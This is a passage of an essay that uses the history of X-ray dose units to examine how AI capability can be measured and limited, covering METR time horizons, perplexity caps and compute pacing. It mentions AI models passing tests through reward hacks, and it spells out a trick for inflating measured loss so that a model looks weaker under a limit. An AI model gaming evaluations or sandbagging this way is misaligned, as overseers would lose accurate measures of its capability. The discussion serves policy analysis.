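The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to remove. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, so no formula based on loss alone can give both their index scores. This more closely resembles the problem of X-ray hardness, where a doctor needed a second measurement to interpret the first.

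Time horizons have unstated conditions too. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its work. It chooses the scaffold after trials on a small set of tasks and checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. The method of marking also matters, since METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A horizon of "12 hours" reported without these details is a little like a dose of 600 r reported without the filter or the size of the irradiated area.

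### Results that depend on the tester

In the German clinic surveys, erythema doses differed mainly because therapists disagreed about what counted as an erythema dose. METR's scale also depends on people, since each task's length comes from timing people on it or, where there is no usable timing, from an estimate. METR calculates that 80 per cent of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of estimates within a factor of 4.

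Some of these errors cancel over many tasks, but a shared bias does not. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons equally leaves their growth rate unchanged. Likewise, a clinic in 1920 could compare doses among its own patients quite well with an instrument that nobody elsewhere could use.

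Loss values from different developers are not directly comparable, because each developer measures loss on its own computer code. Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves. Holzknecht caused a similar problem by keeping his pastille recipe secret, since outsiders could read the colour but not reproduce the material.

A shared test could work like the small chambers that national laboratories sent each other. Ivanov has done something similar for 19 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. He measured them on the same nine collections of text, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens. The leading companies would have to let an outsider run such a test on their unreleased models.

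AI companies have commercial reasons to be careful about what they disclose. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Taylor and Binks checked each other's chambers by measuring the parts separately until they found the error. Other laboratories cannot check METR's result that way without the redacted evidence.

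### Conversions outside their range

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, so every tenfold increase in length adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost as the formula assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

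Converting between scales adds further errors. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that others had estimated from Epoch scores with figures from companies' own work. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI reported and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. But METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work, so these gaps mostly show that the conversion fails on a different kind of task. Kienböck's rule that Tint B equals 10 x failed similarly when doctors began to filter their beams.

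A conversion can also go out of date. Ivanov found that at a fixed perplexity, open-weight models gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. By July 2026, a table made in January 2025 to convert loss to capability would have given estimates about 10 points too low.

### Limits on a proxy

Mutscheller based his limit for X-ray workers on the erythema dose, although nobody knew exactly how large that dose was or how much radiation caused slow-developing damage. A limit on perplexity would have both weaknesses, because developers do not yet have a common way to measure it and nobody knows at what value a model becomes dangerous.

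Mutscheller's limit was still useful, partly because hospitals could allow for the uncertainty cheaply, with a little extra lead. An AI developer that chooses the most cautious value has to give up models it could otherwise build and sell, so it has a strong reason to argue for a looser one.

Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress, if his results carry over to the leading companies' models. He is unsure that they do, especially since a cap would encourage developers to put more effort into everything else.

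Another option is to limit the work instead of the result. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes restricting the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research. In its example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. The British X-ray committee of 1921 similarly limited working hours without having a unit of dose.

Counting work on AI avoids having to measure capability, but people must agree on which work to count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that holds even if companies relabel their projects to escape it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Hours in an X-ray room were easier to count, but they were also an incomplete measure because they left out the strength of the beam.

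### One quantity or several

The roentgen is a unit of a single physical quantity, so two good chambers in the same beam should agree. If they don't, at least one has an error. Two AI tests that rank models differently can both be right, because one model may be better at programming and another at judging an argument.

METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its November tests included work that a program cannot score. According to Newsroom America, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Item response theory can still produce one number from such mixed results, but it assumes a single underlying capability.

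X-ray dose was not really a single quantity either. The same number of roentgens could harm skin differently depending on the hardness of the rays and the time between sessions. Bragg had left hospitals to work out how readings related to results, and the committee defined only what a laboratory could measure. Perplexity might suit a similar role, because it has an exact definition even though few people care about it for its own sake.

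The comparison is weakest in how the measurements relate to what people care about. Ionization in air tracks the energy absorbed in flesh over a wide range of X-ray hardness, but loss has no comparable relationship to capability when models differ in their reinforcement learning.

### Models that developers can train towards a measure

Unlike an X-ray beam, which is unaffected by the choice of unit, an AI model can change in response to the test used to measure it, because developers may train it on that test or on very similar tasks. A model may also find a way to pass without doing the intended work. METR therefore uses software to search its results for such "reward hacks", and several people review the suspicious cases.

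Even an honest result can be hard to interpret. When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that caused most of the drop. METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of task, and that a few tasks strongly affect the result.

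A limit gives a developer the opposite incentive, to make its model look weaker. A developer could easily do this with perplexity by making the model give 5 per cent of its probability to a meaningless token at every step, and discarding that token whenever the model is in use. Every correct token would then have 0.95 times its old probability, so the loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A model with a loss of 0.69 would now measure 0.74 but work exactly as before.

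An inspector with full access would find this trick quickly, though less obvious ones may exist. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives unless a developer deliberately sabotages it. This is probably right for research, where developers want a low loss. A binding limit would give them a reason for sabotage, so the limit would need inspectors as well as a definition. X-ray standards also needed inspection, but mainly to find mistakes.

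### The speed of change

Human skin and air did not change between 1896 and 1928, so a doctor could spend years improving a measure of X-rays while what it measured stayed the same. AI tests, by contrast, can become too easy within months. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from METR's scale. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that the figure would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March she considered this forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours or so. The 95 per cent range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, since few tasks were long enough to test the model properly. METR later warned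 that values above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. Kienböck's photographic strips were also unreliable at the dark end of their scale, but doctors had years to learn where the readings became untrustworthy.

The X-ray committee took three years to get from its first resolution in London to a unit in Stockholm. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would double nine times in three years, growing about 500-fold. If a committee took that long to agree on a scale for AI capability, the hardest tasks on the scale might become trivial for AI systems long before it was adopted.

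Unlike gas tubes, stored AI models do not drift, so a tester can run an old model on a new set of tasks to link the new scale to the old one. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it retested models from 2023 onwards and kept the old values for the earliest ones. The combined trend, which includes the slower early years, had the same doubling time as before, 196 days.
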